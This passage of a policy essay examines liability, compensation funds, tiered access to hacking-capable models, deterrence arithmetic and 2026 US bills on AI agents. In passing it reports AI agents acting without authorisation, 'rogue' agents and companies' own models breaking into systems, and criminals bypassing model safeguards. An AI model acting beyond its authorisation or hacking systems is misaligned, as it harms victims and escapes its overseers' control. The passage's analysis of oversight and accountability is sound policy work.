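A certificate can be useful even if it gives the provider little legal protection, because a buyer such as a hospital could rely on it instead of testing everything itself. The AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyses, would require providers of shopping agents and similar consumer products to register with the Federal Trade Commission. A certificate from a recognised body would create a presumption that the provider had met its duties on matters such as security. Evidence could overturn that presumption, so providers should have more reason to be careful than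 they would under full immunity. The bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent acts without authorisation.

### Paying victims without assigning blame

A no-fault fund compensates victims without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Haykel's examples include the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion of industry money since the 1980s. A similar fund for agents would spare firms the cost of test cases and could give them a predictable bill. It could also compensate the victims of criminals who are never found.

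Haykel warns that such a fund could make firms less careful, as flat-rate insurance can, and could drive away the safest firms if joining were voluntary. He adds that nobody has enough accident data to set the contributions accurately, and suggests starting with a narrow trial covering, for example, unauthorised payments by financial agents.

America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for harm caused by autonomous agents would still give solvent firms a reason to be careful. It would also compensate the victims of users who can't pay or can't be traced, but it wouldn't slow those users down.

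### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Differential access means favouring defenders when deciding who may use AI with strong hacking abilities. A June 2025 proposal divides access into three tiers, based on how dangerous the model is and how well each defender can handle it.

| Tier | Models | Who gets access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Potentially everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
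| Manage access | Medium or higher risk | Vetted users, whose permissions depend on their work | Checks are complicated and exclude some defenders |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A few trusted defenders | Most organisations get no direct benefit |

Companies already use parts of this approach, including Anthropic in Project Glasswing. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI launched a programme in February 2026 in which users can verify their identity to do riskier cybersecurity work, companies can request access for whole teams, and some researchers can apply for an invitation-only version.

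The organisations that most need help are often the least able to use a powerful model safely. A small clinic would probably fail the checks for access to a high-risk model, and it might not have staff who could run one. The proposal therefore gives priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. A government could also keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. These measures help the clinic only if somebody fixes what the tests find.

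The advantage lasts until attackers get a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the strongest ones in hacking ability. Ramakrishnan cites a longer forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that Chinese open models would have Mythos's hacking abilities within a year and a half.

In the Moody's figures, organisations took a median of 107 days to patch flaws with no known exploitation. If they patch at a steady rate, the share of systems still exposed when defenders' head start ends depends heavily on how soon the software's maker releases a fix.

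| Length of head start | Still exposed if the fix is ready on day one | Still exposed if the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% | 81% |
| 7 months | 25% | 45% |
| 18 months | 3% | 5% |

These figures are optimistic, because the model has to find the flaw first and some organisations never install the fix. A head start of a few months helps a cloud provider that can patch its own systems quickly much more than it helps organisations that patch late. Paying for more maintainers and faster testing may help those organisations more than early access to a better model would.

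Attackers may also steal a model or bypass its safeguards. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Criminals who bypassed those safeguards wouldn't have to wait for open models to become as capable.

### Making criminals easier to catch

Extra liability has little effect on a criminal whom nobody can find. A government can respond by making punishments harsher or by catching more criminals. In the worked example, a criminal who cares only about averages will pay for care if

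qS(p₀ − p₁) > c

where q is the chance of being caught after an accident, S is the punishment expressed in money, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with care, and c is the cost of care. With the earlier figures of 6%, 1% and $20,000, qS has to exceed $400,000.

| Chance of being caught | Punishment needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000,000 |
| 10% | $4,000,000 |
| 40% | $1,000,000 |
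| 80% | $500,000 |

Catching ten times as many criminals has the same effect here as making the punishment ten times larger. But a fine can't take more than a criminal owns. If a criminal has $500,000, no fine is large enough to deter them unless the chance of being caught is at least 80%. Prison can add to the punishment, but sentences can only be so long. Better detection is therefore more useful against people who are poor and hard to find.

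Larger penalties suit rich firms that sometimes escape detection, because these firms can pay them. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's terms, they are disappearing defendants but not judgment-proof. If victims detected one in five of a company's accidents, a court could multiply its damages by five. But this would also punish companies for looking for accidents that nobody else had noticed, as Anthropic did when it searched its test records. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Courts could reduce this problem by charging only ordinary damages to companies that report their own accidents.

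Requiring agents to identify themselves could help catch more careless actors. Under the AI AGENT Act, NIST, a federal standards agency, would choose or develop ways for websites to check an agent's identity, registration and actions. Websites could then block a misbehaving agent and trace its provider. These checks would mainly affect users of ordinary commercial agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be that user, so a criminal could use one to avoid identification.

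Companies also need to find the agents on their own networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write standards for keeping an up-to-date inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. An inventory could reveal agents that employees installed without permission. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking federal contracts to meet them.

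A logging requirement might make careful firms delay deploying agents, much as the rules on electronic evidence delayed hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Criminals would ignore the requirement. Adding some protection for firms that supervise their agents well would reduce this problem.

Providers can also check customers before selling them access to dangerous capabilities. An identity check makes it riskier for criminals to use a commercial model under their own names. Some would switch to stolen API keys or run models on private hardware. Running private models could still slow them down if those models were weaker. The checks also burden legitimate users, especially volunteers who maintain software and have no company to vouch for them.

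### Proposals in Congress in 2026

Break-ins by AI companies' own models prompted several federal proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

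Two broader legislative drafts contain related measures. The Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act would require outside audits of leading developers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026).

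| Proposal | Relevant measure | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liability for developers and deployers, registration of foreign providers | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care for developers and deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Mandatory outside audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act | Registration, certification and identity standards | In a Senate committee, July 2026 |
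| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for inventories and logs | Announced for introduction in the House, September 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft, October 2026 |

Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would override state AI laws, so a weak federal law could remove existing protections, such as requirements in California and New York that leading developers disclose their precautions against serious misuse.

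Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, after winning control of both chambers, Democrats were preparing new bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.
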